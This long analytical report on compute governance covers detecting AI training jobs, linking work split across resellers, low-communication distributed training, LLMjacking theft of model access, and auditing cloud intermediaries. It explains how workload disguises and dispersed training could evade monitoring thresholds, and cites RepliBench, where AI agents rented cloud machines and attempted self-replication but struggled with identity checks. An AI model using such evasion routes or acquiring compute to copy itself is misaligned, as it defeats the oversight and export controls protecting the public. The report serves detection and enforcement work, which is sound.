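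Suppose 250 of a provider's customers run jobs large enough to reach R, and 50 of them are training models. Seferis and Fist's thresholds would mark all 250 for inspection. If the measured error rates held in practice, the classifier would flag 49 of the 50 customers training models and about six of the other 200. The provider would then have about 55 customers to look into instead of 250, though nearly all of the 49 might be training lawfully.

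The tenant of a bare metal server could withhold or falsify these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier used these recordings to separate training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable step was the optimiser update, in which training changes the model's parameters.

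Disguises slowed training in this test too, by 28% to 69%. One type of disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but detection rose to at least 98% when Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule for detecting the dip in power during the optimiser update. They tested only one chip, and a provider would need a probe for each chip it wanted to check. However, the provider owns the power supply, so it could collect this evidence without the tenant's help.

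Rahman and Tajdari point out that linking jobs requires classifying them, because a host that mistakes training for something else will leave its compute out of the total. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classifying jobs that a customer has split across accounts, providers or clusters as an unsolved problem. Even with a perfect classifier, five providers hosting parts of the same training run would each know only that they were hosting some training, and would still have to find out that the parts belonged together.

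### When each customer is an intermediary

The algorithm for adding up jobs starts from a customer's identity. If an end user buys the five jobs through five resellers, each reseller is a separate customer, and no provider's records contain more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations for any of them. In this example the rate test would still flag each reseller, because 10,000 chips is far above R. If the end user buys smaller jobs and runs them in parallel, each may be below every threshold, and the provider has no reason to compare them.

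Resale can also produce the opposite mistake. A reseller with 50 customers, each using 3 × 10²⁴ operations, has a combined total of 1.5 × 10²⁶, although nobody has trained a model of that size. To correct both errors, the provider needs records that follow the end user and not the account:

| Arrangement | Total under each account | Total for each end user |
|---|---|---|
| One end user buys five jobs through five resellers | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
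| One reseller serves 50 unrelated end users | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Seferis and Fist's proposed exchange of records could provide these totals if resellers took part and reported their customers. Each record would need a number identifying the end user, the job's start and end times, how many operations it ran and at what rate, and its traffic with outside machines. All providers would have to use the same number for the same end user, because records with separate numbers would protect the end user's name but couldn't be added up. A central body could issue the numbers after checking who owns each company, so that two subsidiaries of one developer are counted together.

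If one of the five resellers does not report, the other four records still add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶. If two do not, the total is 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. Even if all five report, the comparison could come too late. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes reports twice a year, but the five jobs take less than six months, so the last could finish before anyone has compared the figures.

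Seferis and Fist think the obstacles to sharing are mainly political and legislative, because governments would have to agree on a common procedure. But they suggest that providers could start sharing voluntarily. Providers have reason to send their records to a central body instead of to one another, because the records would reveal their customers to competitors. The central body would then hold a detailed account of the AI industry's activity, which would need strict protection.

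Without a common number, providers can look for technical links. For sequential jobs, the partly trained model has to move from one provider to the next, so a very large upload at the end of one job may match a download at the start of another. A match is weak evidence by itself, because companies routinely move large models and datasets. For parallel jobs, a provider could search for accounts that regularly exchange data, whoever their customers are. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share what they see.

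### Training with little communication between sites

When Seferis and Fist wrote, they could argue that parallel jobs would be detectable from their traffic. In ordinary training, copies of a model exchange updates after every step, and each update is about as large as the model. Methods such as DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) let the copies train separately for many steps before combining their results. The examples that Seferis and Fist cite used four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). These methods reduced communication about 500-fold.

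Developers have since trained much larger models over the internet. In *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described what they called the largest collaborative run of this kind. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters. They repeatedly computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. On several standard tests the model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model of similar size that Meta trained conventionally.

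Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, which allows a rough comparison with the legal thresholds:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.5% |
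| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.03% |

Pluralis-8B was smaller but used weaker equipment. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, joined and left over 40 days, and the run was 63% as efficient as a centralized H100 cluster. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second network, but model size alone does not determine the number of operations used in training.

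All four runs in the table used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing used for leading models. The computing used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in roughly five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that organisers will gather enough chips for it this decade.

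Volunteer projects may be a poor guide to what a wealthy end user could do with capacity from several resellers. Kryś and colleagues call training "decentralised" when a community runs it without a central coordinator, and "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several sites. They note that leading companies already train models across more than one data centre, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5. An end user renting from resellers would resemble these companies, since it could choose a few large sites with good connections. Rahman's model of such training suggests that runs above current legal thresholds are feasible on dispersed hardware, though less efficient than in one place.

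Seferis and Fist argue that low-communication training should remain detectable because a frontier model would still exchange a great deal of data even after a 1,000-fold reduction, the exchanges happen at regular intervals, and each part of a frontier run would still be large. The Covenant run allows a rough check of the data threshold, D. Its participants exchanged updates once every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full updates after every step.

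Seferis and Fist would calculate the threshold D from the model's size and number of updates, then reduce it by a "few orders of magnitude". Covenant's exchanges would have been too small to link the jobs if a provider had reduced D 1,000-fold, but large enough if it had reduced D 10,000-fold. For a model of this size, the 10,000-fold reduction puts D at roughly 5,000 gigabytes over the whole run, and an ordinary company might send that much to another site in backups. Covenant's participants also exchanged updates through a commercial storage service, so each provider would have seen traffic to that service instead of to the other participants.

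Regular timing may then be more useful than volume. If two jobs at different providers both exchange data for 70 seconds every 21 minutes, always at the same moments, they are probably working together. An unrelated job with its own fixed schedule could match by coincidence, but small differences in timing would usually cause the two jobs' bursts to drift apart over a few days. To check this, the providers need to share the times of the bursts but not their contents.

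This sign could also become less reliable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method in which groups of chips do not wait for one another. Each group keeps working while it sends parts of the model to a central synchroniser in the background. Without shared pauses, the traffic from different sites may have less of a common rhythm. Google designed the method so that a broken chip would not stop a whole training run, and reports results comparable to ordinary training.

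Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if parts of a model could train almost independently, and suggest that chips may then have to attest to their own work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. Rahman recommends adding evidence that doesn't depend on traffic, including chip tracking, whistleblowers and forensic accounting. An end user who divides a job among five resellers still has to pay all five, and the payments may lead back to one company even if the machines never appear to communicate.

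## Telling stolen capacity from purchased capacity

A provider can trace payments to an end user only if someone paid for the capacity. Some of the capacity intermediaries sell comes from hijacked accounts, stolen cards or free trial credit, and the provider has to distinguish these cases from paid resale before acting against an account holder.

### Who pays and who agreed

Two questions separate most cases: did the party that bears the cost agree to this use, and does the provider know the end user?

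| How the user got the capacity | Who bears the cost | Did that party agree? | Does the provider know the end user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked account | The account's owner, unless the provider waives the bill | No | No |
| Account opened with a stolen card or false identity | The cardholder, or the provider if nobody pays | No | No |
| Abuse of free credit | The provider | Only to a trial by a genuine new customer | Usually not |
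| Undisclosed resale of paid capacity | The intermediary, from what its buyers pay | Yes | No |
| Authorised resale | The reseller or the end customer | Yes | Sometimes |

A company that a provider has blocked may open an account under another name and pay in full. It has deceived the provider about who it is, but it has bought the capacity. If a front company rents the chips on its behalf, this is undisclosed resale. The accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent in February 2026 may include some used to buy capacity and others used to steal it.

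Abuse of free credit differs from legitimate use mainly in scale and honesty. A student who spends a $100 welcome credit is using it as the provider intended, but someone who opens 300 accounts under invented names obtains $30,000 of capacity by deception and can resell it at a profit for almost any price. Poison Claude, the proxy service described earlier, openly told customers that it ran on such credit. Accounts opened for this purpose tend to be new, resemble one another, and become inactive once the credit runs out. Many genuine customers also leave after a trial, but their spending and activity usually differ from one customer to the next.

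### Stolen keys and logins

Security researchers call the theft of access to hosted models "LLMjacking", after the large language models (LLMs) that the thieves use. The term comes from Sysdig, a cloud security company. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an intruder who took cloud credentials from a server running vulnerable software and had a program that could test them against ten AI services. At this stage the program only checked what each credential could do, without sending the models any real queries.

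Some requests came from software that can pool many accounts behind one address, so Brucato inferred that the intruder wanted to sell access. He calculated that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day in the worst case, which assumes that the thief uses 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions without a break, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens.

*LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (Sysdig, 2025) describes a proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. The proxy's status page listed 36 keys for accounts with OpenAI, Google, AWS and Microsoft, and recorded 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days. The page showed a cost of $21,868, but this priced every token as input (the text a user sends), which is cheaper than the model's output. Sysdig assumed equal amounts of input and output and estimated nearly $50,000. The requests averaged about 16,700 tokens, much longer than most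 answers, so most of the tokens were probably input and the true cost was probably closer to $21,868.

Even so, a month of use at that rate would cost about $143,000 at official prices, and the proxy would have needed nearly 4,800 subscribers to cover it. Sysdig says the owners of the stolen keys pay instead. One owner may have paid most of the bill, because Claude models on AWS accounted for $17,828 of the $21,868 and the page listed only one AWS key. However, the page doesn't show whether the same key was in use throughout.

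Sysdig found some of these proxies through decoy accounts it had set up for intruders to attack. One intruder used a model in a decoy account to write a program for contacting proxies. The logged request contained web addresses, which the researchers used to find the servers.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered a similar operation from the prohibited images that someone was generating with customers' keys on its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and built software that let other people use them. Those people made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft did not give the court a total for its losses, but said they exceeded the $5,000 minimum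 for a claim under the US computer-fraud law.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into people who wrote the tools, people who supplied them, often at several prices, and people who used them. Microsoft wrote that the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources, but told the court it did not know precisely how the defendants had obtained all the keys.

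Microsoft sued in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. After the court unsealed the filings in January, members began to blame one another, and some apparently sent names to Microsoft's lawyers. One person claimed in an email that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but may have been trying to shift suspicion. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to criminal investigators.

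The complaint contains allegations, not court findings. Three of the accused users apparently made nothing that broke the content rules, so a provider that looked only for prohibited images, Microsoft's starting point, would have missed them.

A thief who controls a whole cloud account can use it to rent chips as well as to access models. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an AWS customer in November 2025. The intruder found credentials in publicly readable storage, gained administrator rights, and used nine hosted models. The intruder then rented a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark could not establish why the intruder shut it down, or whether the plan was to train a model or to resell the capacity.

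Those five minutes cost less than $3, so an alert based on the size of the bill would have missed the server. Brucato and Clark recommend watching for models that nobody in the organisation normally uses. Here the intruder had to accept new terms before running some of the Claude models, which left a record the owner could have noticed.

### Accounts opened by deception

A thief can obtain computing capacity by deceiving a provider into opening a new account, without using another customer's login. Charles Parks, a cryptocurrency promoter from Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. SC Media's *Cryptojacking scheme nets imprisonment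 for fraudster* reports that he rented the capacity between January and August 2021 through organisations he controlled. Charltons Quantum adds that he used false names and gave misleading business reasons. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

Parks used the capacity himself, but a reseller could obtain it in the same way. No other customer could have noticed a strange bill, because the accounts were his own and the providers were the victims. Nobody who expected to pay the normal price would knowingly have spent $3.5 million to earn $1 million, so a customer whose work is worth much less than it costs may not intend to pay. A provider can apply this test to mining, where it can estimate the income, but hardly to a research group or start-up, which may reasonably spend money for years before earning any.

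An AI agent, a model that can operate software to carry out a task, could also try to open an account. The UK AI Security Institute tested parts of this in RepliBench, published in April 2025. The five models it tested could rent machines from cloud providers and set them up, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer checks. RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks also covered other abilities, such as copying a model's files. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

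### The evidence each case leaves

A provider can compare an account's past with its present, and the people who complain with the people who pay:

| Evidence | Hijacked account | Stolen card or false identity | Free-credit abuse | Undisclosed paid resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | A long ordinary history, then an abrupt change | Little or no history | Many new, similar accounts | Many users from the start, or steady growth |
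| Regions and services | New ones that the owner has never used | No earlier pattern to compare | Whatever the credit covers | Often stable, since buyers want what the reseller advertises |
| Spending | A sudden jump | A fast rise until a payment fails | Stops near the credit limit | Follows the contract or the reseller's sales |
| Payment | The owner disputes the bill | The cardholder disputes the charge, or nobody pays | None | The reseller pays its invoices |
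| Likely complainant | The account's owner | The cardholder or the provider | The provider | Nobody |

Authorised resale can produce the same logins and spending as undisclosed resale, but it comes with paperwork, such as a reseller agreement and any customer reports the agreement requires.

A sudden change in usage is good evidence of theft only if the account's owner can't explain it. A company that launches a product may move into three new regions and spend ten times as much in a week. An engineer comparing models may try six of them on a Saturday. These customers can usually explain the change within hours and show who did the work.

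Paid invoices suggest that the account holder accepted the use, but a company with automatic payments may pay for a thief's use without noticing. If the proxy in Sysdig's example had spread its costs evenly over 36 keys, each owner would have lost about $607, or 0.3% of the bill for a company that spends $200,000 a month. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, recommends that both security and finance staff review unexpected spending. Finance staff can see that the amount is wrong, but they may need the security team to find which key the charges came from.

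Most thefts eventually leave someone with a bill for capacity they didn't use, and that person has a strong reason to report it. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* mentions victims who described such thefts on social media. With paid resale, nobody has the same reason to complain, because the end user gets the capacity, the intermediary keeps its margin and the provider receives its money. The provider may hear about the arrangement if it breaks down, for example because the reseller stops paying or sells half a chip as a whole one. Otherwise the provider has to look for resale on its own, using the methods described in earlier sections.

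The published cases can't show whether theft is more common than paid resale. Sysdig could start from decoys, and Microsoft from prohibited images and customers whose keys were missing, but an investigator studying a reseller with satisfied buyers has no comparable starting point.

### When the buyer believes the access is legitimate

Stolen access can also reach a buyer who thinks the seller is an ordinary business. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace marketed as "The Unified LLM API Gateway". It offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, conclude that the marketplace had no permission to sell this access. They do not report what its buyers believed, but a customer could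 easily have mistaken it for a lawful aggregator.

Cohen and Fogel trace the marketplace's supply to model servers that organisations ran themselves and had left open to the internet without a password. The owner of such a server gets no itemised bill from a model company and might notice only that the server has become slow, so this kind of theft is less likely to produce a complaint. Cohen and Fogel's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about five weeks. That count includes attacks by other groups, so it does not measure the marketplace's size. By late January, a separate campaign accounted for 60% of the traffic.

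The price is some evidence of what a buyer knew. A seller could offer 40% off because it has a volume discount or is selling capacity it can't use, but the 95% discounts of the cheapest proxies are much harder to explain by legitimate means. Instructions for getting around content rules are stronger evidence, and Microsoft alleges that the users it sued knew their access was unlawful. An invoice, a company address and ordinary terms of service suggest that the buyer thought the purchase was legitimate, although a dishonest seller can produce all of these.

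Suppose a design studio in Lisbon buys model access from such a marketplace, which sends the studio's requests with a key that belongs to an engineering firm in Ohio. The model provider sees unusual traffic on the Ohio account. Before it suspends anyone, it should establish several things:

1. **Whether the owner recognises the traffic.** The provider should use contact details that are older than the change, because an intruder may have replaced the email address on the account.
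2. **Whether the records support the owner's answer.** A firm that sold its own key may claim theft when the provider calls. If the firm created the key for an outside address and paid rising bills for six months, it probably agreed to the use. If the key was visible in code that the firm had published, and the strange traffic began a day later, theft is more likely.
3. **Whether the marketplace is using this key.** A test purchase with a marked request can show this, though not how the marketplace got the key.
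4. **Whether the buyer has an account of its own.** The studio may also be an ordinary customer of the provider. A shared internet address or a similar prompt would not justify closing that account, especially if the studio thought it was buying from an authorised seller.

The provider may have less evidence than it expects for telling stolen capacity from purchased capacity. Microsoft keeps prompts and generated content for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but some approved customers can turn this storage off. The standard activity log for AWS's Bedrock service identifies the account and the model, but AWS records prompts and answers only if the customer has asked it to. An investigator may have to rely on the key, the connecting address and the time of each request, and should copy those records before they expire.

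The provider can stop the traffic before it has answered all these questions. It can cut off the marketplace by disabling one key and leave the rest of the Ohio account running. If the firm's own product uses the same key, the provider should help the firm install a new one first, or at least warn it that the product will stop working.

While a provider watches a hijacked account, the account's owner is billed for the stolen capacity, whereas watching a network of accounts funded by the provider's own free credit spends the provider's money. The proxy that Sysdig studied used about $4,800 of capacity a day by Sysdig's low estimate, so three days of quiet observation would have added over $14,000 to the victims' bills. A provider that wants to keep watching should tell the owner and agree to cover the charges.

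### Restoring an account or enforcing a contract

In a theft, the provider's first task is to remove the intruder without locking out the owner. Cancelling the stolen key may not be enough. In the November 2025 attack, the intruder used 19 identities within the victim's AWS organisation, including a new administrator account, and set up the rented server to accept connections without AWS credentials. The owner and the provider therefore have to look for everything the intruder created, shut down unfamiliar machines and replace every exposed credential. AWS's contract normally makes the account holder responsible for the bill, so a victim may depend on the company's willingness to waive the charges.

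An account opened with a stolen card or an invented identity has no rightful owner who needs access restored, so the provider can close it, refund the cardholder and keep the records for the police. If the account used free credit, the provider can cancel the remaining credit and require a verified identity or a working payment method before granting more. This gives a genuine customer flagged by mistake a way to continue.

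Paid resale requires a slower response. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers to rent out or lend its products unless the agreement or product documentation allows it, so if the Ohio firm had knowingly sold its key, it would have broken its contract rather than been the victim of a theft. Microsoft's usual procedure for abuse of the Azure OpenAI Service is a reasonable model for such a case. An employee reviews the evidence, and the company emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft reserves the right to suspend access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

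For resale, the provider could demand the end users' names by a fixed date, forbid the intermediary from adding new end users in the meantime, and end the service if it refuses. The provider may have to end the service sooner if it has good reason to think that an end user is under sanctions or that continued access would breach export controls. It should also save its own allocation and login records before sending the demand, since a dishonest intermediary will have time to delete the records it holds.

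## Auditing an intermediary

An intermediary that agrees to name its end users can still leave some out or give false names. The provider can check for this by auditing the intermediary, which means comparing its account of its business with records it can't easily alter, such as the provider's allocation log, bank statements and the customers' own invoices.

### The right to inspect

The contract needs to give the provider the right to see the intermediary's records. It should specify which records the intermediary must keep and for how long, and require the intermediary to obtain the same right from any reseller it supplies. The notice period for an audit should be short, since two months' warning would give a dishonest intermediary time to prepare false records.

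Such a clause is of little use unless refusal has consequences. Trading Center's *Nvidia, Huang riferisce lo stop a Megaspeed* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list after the company denied Nvidia's inspectors access to some boxes during a site visit. A chip supplier can impose this penalty without going to court, but it only hurts a customer that wants more chips. A provider that rents out capacity can also switch that capacity off.

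### From the customer list to the machines

An audit could proceed as follows:

1. The provider chooses a past period and copies its own records of which chips the intermediary held and when. It does this before giving notice.
2. The intermediary lists everyone who used the capacity in that period, with their chip-hours. The list includes other resellers, trial users and its own staff.
3. The auditor compares each customer's contract, invoices, payments and usage log.
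4. The auditor takes a random sample of customers and checks their identities against company registers and other outside sources. It contacts them using details that did not come from the intermediary.
5. The auditor inspects the machines, or the accounts and software that control them.
6. The auditor asks the intermediary to explain everything that does not match, and checks each explanation against another record.

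Comparing documents can reveal what no single document would. If a company in Shenzhen pays the bills of a small design firm in Penang, the Shenzhen company may be the real user. Usage without an invoice might come from a free trial or a hidden customer. A contract without usage may mean the deal never went ahead, which is why Megaspeed's contract records could not establish who had used its chips.

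What the auditor must inspect depends on who owns the machines. If the intermediary rents from the provider, the provider already knows where the chips are, and the auditor mainly needs to see who has logins and how the intermediary has divided the servers. If a cloud company bought its servers, a chip supplier auditing it must first confirm that the servers are still there.

An auditor who only counts server cases can be fooled by dummies. US prosecutors allege that people associated with the server maker Super Micro helped divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme used dummy server shells and sent the real machines onward after inspections. An auditor should therefore turn the machines on, read the chips' identifiers and, where the hardware allows it, ask for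 attestation, the signed proof of identity described earlier.

### A worked reconciliation

Suppose an intermediary rents 1,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 720 hours. It has 1,000 × 720 = 720,000 chip-hours to account for:

| Item | Chip-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity rented from the provider | 720,000 | 100% |
| Use by declared customers | 560,000 | 77.8% |
| Measured idle time | 90,000 | 12.5% |
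| Unexplained | 70,000 | 9.7% |

The unexplained 70,000 chip-hours are equivalent to about 97 chips running all month. If the chips are H100s, their aggregate TPP is about 1.5 million, far below the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule. But the same total could also come from 758 chips running for 92 hours, which would exceed the threshold. The auditor needs the hourly log to tell which it was.

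The gap does not prove that the intermediary hid a customer, because its engineers may have run tests and it may not have billed for failed jobs. Suppose it attributes 25,000 chip-hours to tests and 17,000 to failed jobs, and its logs support both figures. That leaves 28,000 chip-hours unexplained. If these are spread evenly over all 1,000 chips, at 28 hours each, they could be time spent preparing machines for the next customer. If they are all on the same 40 chips, at 700 hours each, somebody probably used those chips for nearly the whole month, and the auditor should ask who had the logins.

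The unexplained time could also be larger than the table shows. Customers often leave rented chips idle, so the same hour can be counted as both billed and idle. If 30,000 of the 90,000 idle hours belong to paying customers, the table counts them twice, and the unexplained time is 100,000 chip-hours, or 13.9%. If all 90,000 do, it is 160,000. The auditor therefore has to compare the two records chip by chip instead of subtracting the totals.

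The auditor can also compare the intermediary's receipts with its declared sales. At $3 per chip-hour, declared customers should have paid $1.68 million. If the intermediary's bank statements show $1.88 million from customers, the extra $200,000 is about $2.86 for each unexplained chip-hour. That is close to the normal price, so an undeclared customer may have bought those hours. The auditor can then look up who sent the extra payments, though they could also be deposits or late payments for an earlier month.

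Even a perfect match would not rule out a hidden customer, because the intermediary could have added that customer's hours to a declared customer's total, or the declared customer could be a front for someone else.

### How many customer records to check

An auditor who can't investigate every customer can check a random sample of customer records. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that all n records in the sample are true is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is false is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 5% are false and a check always exposes a false record, 59 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

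Checks are rarely that reliable, because a shell company, for example, may pass them. If a check exposes a false record only 60% of the time, the auditor has to replace p with 0.6p, and needs more checks for the same 95% chance:

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed if a check always works | Checks needed if it works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |

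If all 59 records pass, some of the unchecked records may still be false. The auditor can say only that this result would have been unlikely if the checks were reliable and at least 5% of all the records were false.

The formula assumes a long list. If five of 100 customer records are false, checking 59 different records finds at least one false record about 99% of the time. But a dishonest intermediary may need only one false record. If it has 200 customers and hides a large AI company behind one of them, 59 checks have only a 29.5% chance of including that record.

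The auditor should either check all the largest customers and a sample of the rest, or pick chip-hours at random and check the customers who used them. A random sample of 59 chip-hours has a 95% chance of including a given customer that used 5% of the capacity, however many small customers are on the list.

### Customers missing from the list

Checking every customer on the intermediary's list will not reveal a customer missing from it. The intermediary in the example could produce flawless files for all its declared customers and leave out the buyer of the 70,000 chip-hours.

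To find omitted customers, the auditor has to trace entries in the provider's allocation log back to the list. The auditor picks random chip-hours from the full 720,000 and asks the intermediary who was using each one. Since 9.7% of the chip-hours are unexplained, 30 draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one unexplained hour. An honest intermediary may be unable to say who used that hour, while a dishonest one will probably name a declared customer.

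The auditor can test the intermediary's answer by asking the customer it named how much capacity that customer bought. Suppose the intermediary assigns the 70,000 hidden chip-hours to a film studio that bought 50,000, and reports the studio's total as 120,000. The studio's invoices would show only 50,000. This test works because the studio has no reason to lie. It would fail with a front company set up to hide the real user, which would confirm whatever figure the intermediary gave.

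An intermediary that buys from several providers can also hide a customer by serving them on chips outside the audit. One provider can't see the others' logs, so the auditor would need the intermediary's purchase records from all its suppliers. Test purchases can also reveal sales missing from the list, but only if the intermediary sells to strangers.

### Nscale's customer in Norway

A lender can also require an intermediary or cloud company to monitor its customers. Nscale, a British cloud company backed by Nvidia, filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator on 18 September 2026. The prospectus does not name Nscale's largest customer, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). An exhibit to Nscale's earlier draft registration does name a customer called Spring, a Singapore company. The exhibit is a $105 million loan agreement, signed on 12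 June 2025 and restated that September, for which Macquarie Bank acts as agent. The loan finances 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway.

Dina notes that neither document mentions ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The Financial Times reported that Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary, that it provided nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 revenue, and that the arrangement was legal. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* puts Spring's contribution at $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue.

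Because of the connection to ByteDance, Macquarie required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might breach US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware. A third party also did due diligence on both Spring and ByteDance. Nscale therefore knew who owned its customer, so this was not undisclosed resale, although investors who read only the prospectus were not told of the connection.

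The lender had good reason to ask for monitoring, since a breach of export controls could have ended the contract that was paying for the loan. But Nscale had a strong reason not to look closely, because the customer it had to report on supplied 73% of its revenue. The press accounts do not define an anomaly or mention any that Nscale reported. An engineer in Beijing logging in to the Norwegian servers would presumably have been normal use. Spring subletting the servers to a blacklisted company would not have been, but the telemetry might have looked much the same if the new user also trained language models.

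Nscale must now apply for a US licence to continue serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). At about 36,000 TPP each, 2,304 B200s provide roughly 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

On 1 December the Financial Times reported that Nscale also had undisclosed agreements worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers. One is to lease Tencent around 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its article *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA*.

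Loan papers are useful to an auditor because lenders want to know where repayments will come from and what they can seize if payments stop. Bloomberg News found the serial number of a server rack in filings about a loan to a Chinese company, which had offered the rack as collateral. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how reporters entered the number in a public warranty database. It matched a rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte that holds 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The United States had never allowed such chips to be shipped to China without a license. Gigabyte would not disclose who had originally bought the rack, but an auditor with a contractual right to the sales records could have checked them for the buyer.

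### Nvidia's conditions for cloud partners

Nvidia can also put pressure on cloud companies, because they need its chips. News organisations reported several new conditions in 2026, but Nvidia has confirmed only some of them:

| Condition | Who reported or announced it | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| At least 51% of services must go to non-Chinese customers | Financial Times, from unnamed sources | Neither confirmed nor denied |
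| South-east Asian firms must join Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service, to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners | Bloomberg, from unnamed sources | No comment in the coverage |
| Cloud companies in one programme may rent only to customers Nvidia approves | Wall Street Journal | Denied pausing the programme |
| Non-American neoclouds will have to join Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia, 30 November | Announced |

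The Financial Times reported the 51% condition on 3 November, citing five people, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams gave the instruction verbally, and that it applied worldwide to new deals but not existing leases. When AFP asked about the condition, Nvidia did not address it and said that American policy encourages clouds to "win business everywhere they can", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

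Without a written version of the condition, a cloud company can't be sure what it has to measure. Tom's Hardware gives the figure as 51% of services, while TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* gives it as 51% of revenue. If Chinese customers use 45% of the chip-hours but pay 40% more per chip-hour, they provide about 53% of the revenue. The company would then meet the condition if services are measured in chip-hours, but break it if revenue is the measure.

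Undisclosed resale could also change the result. In the invented example, suppose Chinese companies account for 260,000 of the 560,000 declared chip-hours, or 46%. If another Chinese company used the unexplained 70,000, the Chinese share would be 330,000 of 630,000, or 52%. A company could also meet the condition while serving mostly Chinese groups if it recorded subsidiaries such as Spring as Singaporean. Companies have a motive to do this. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US".

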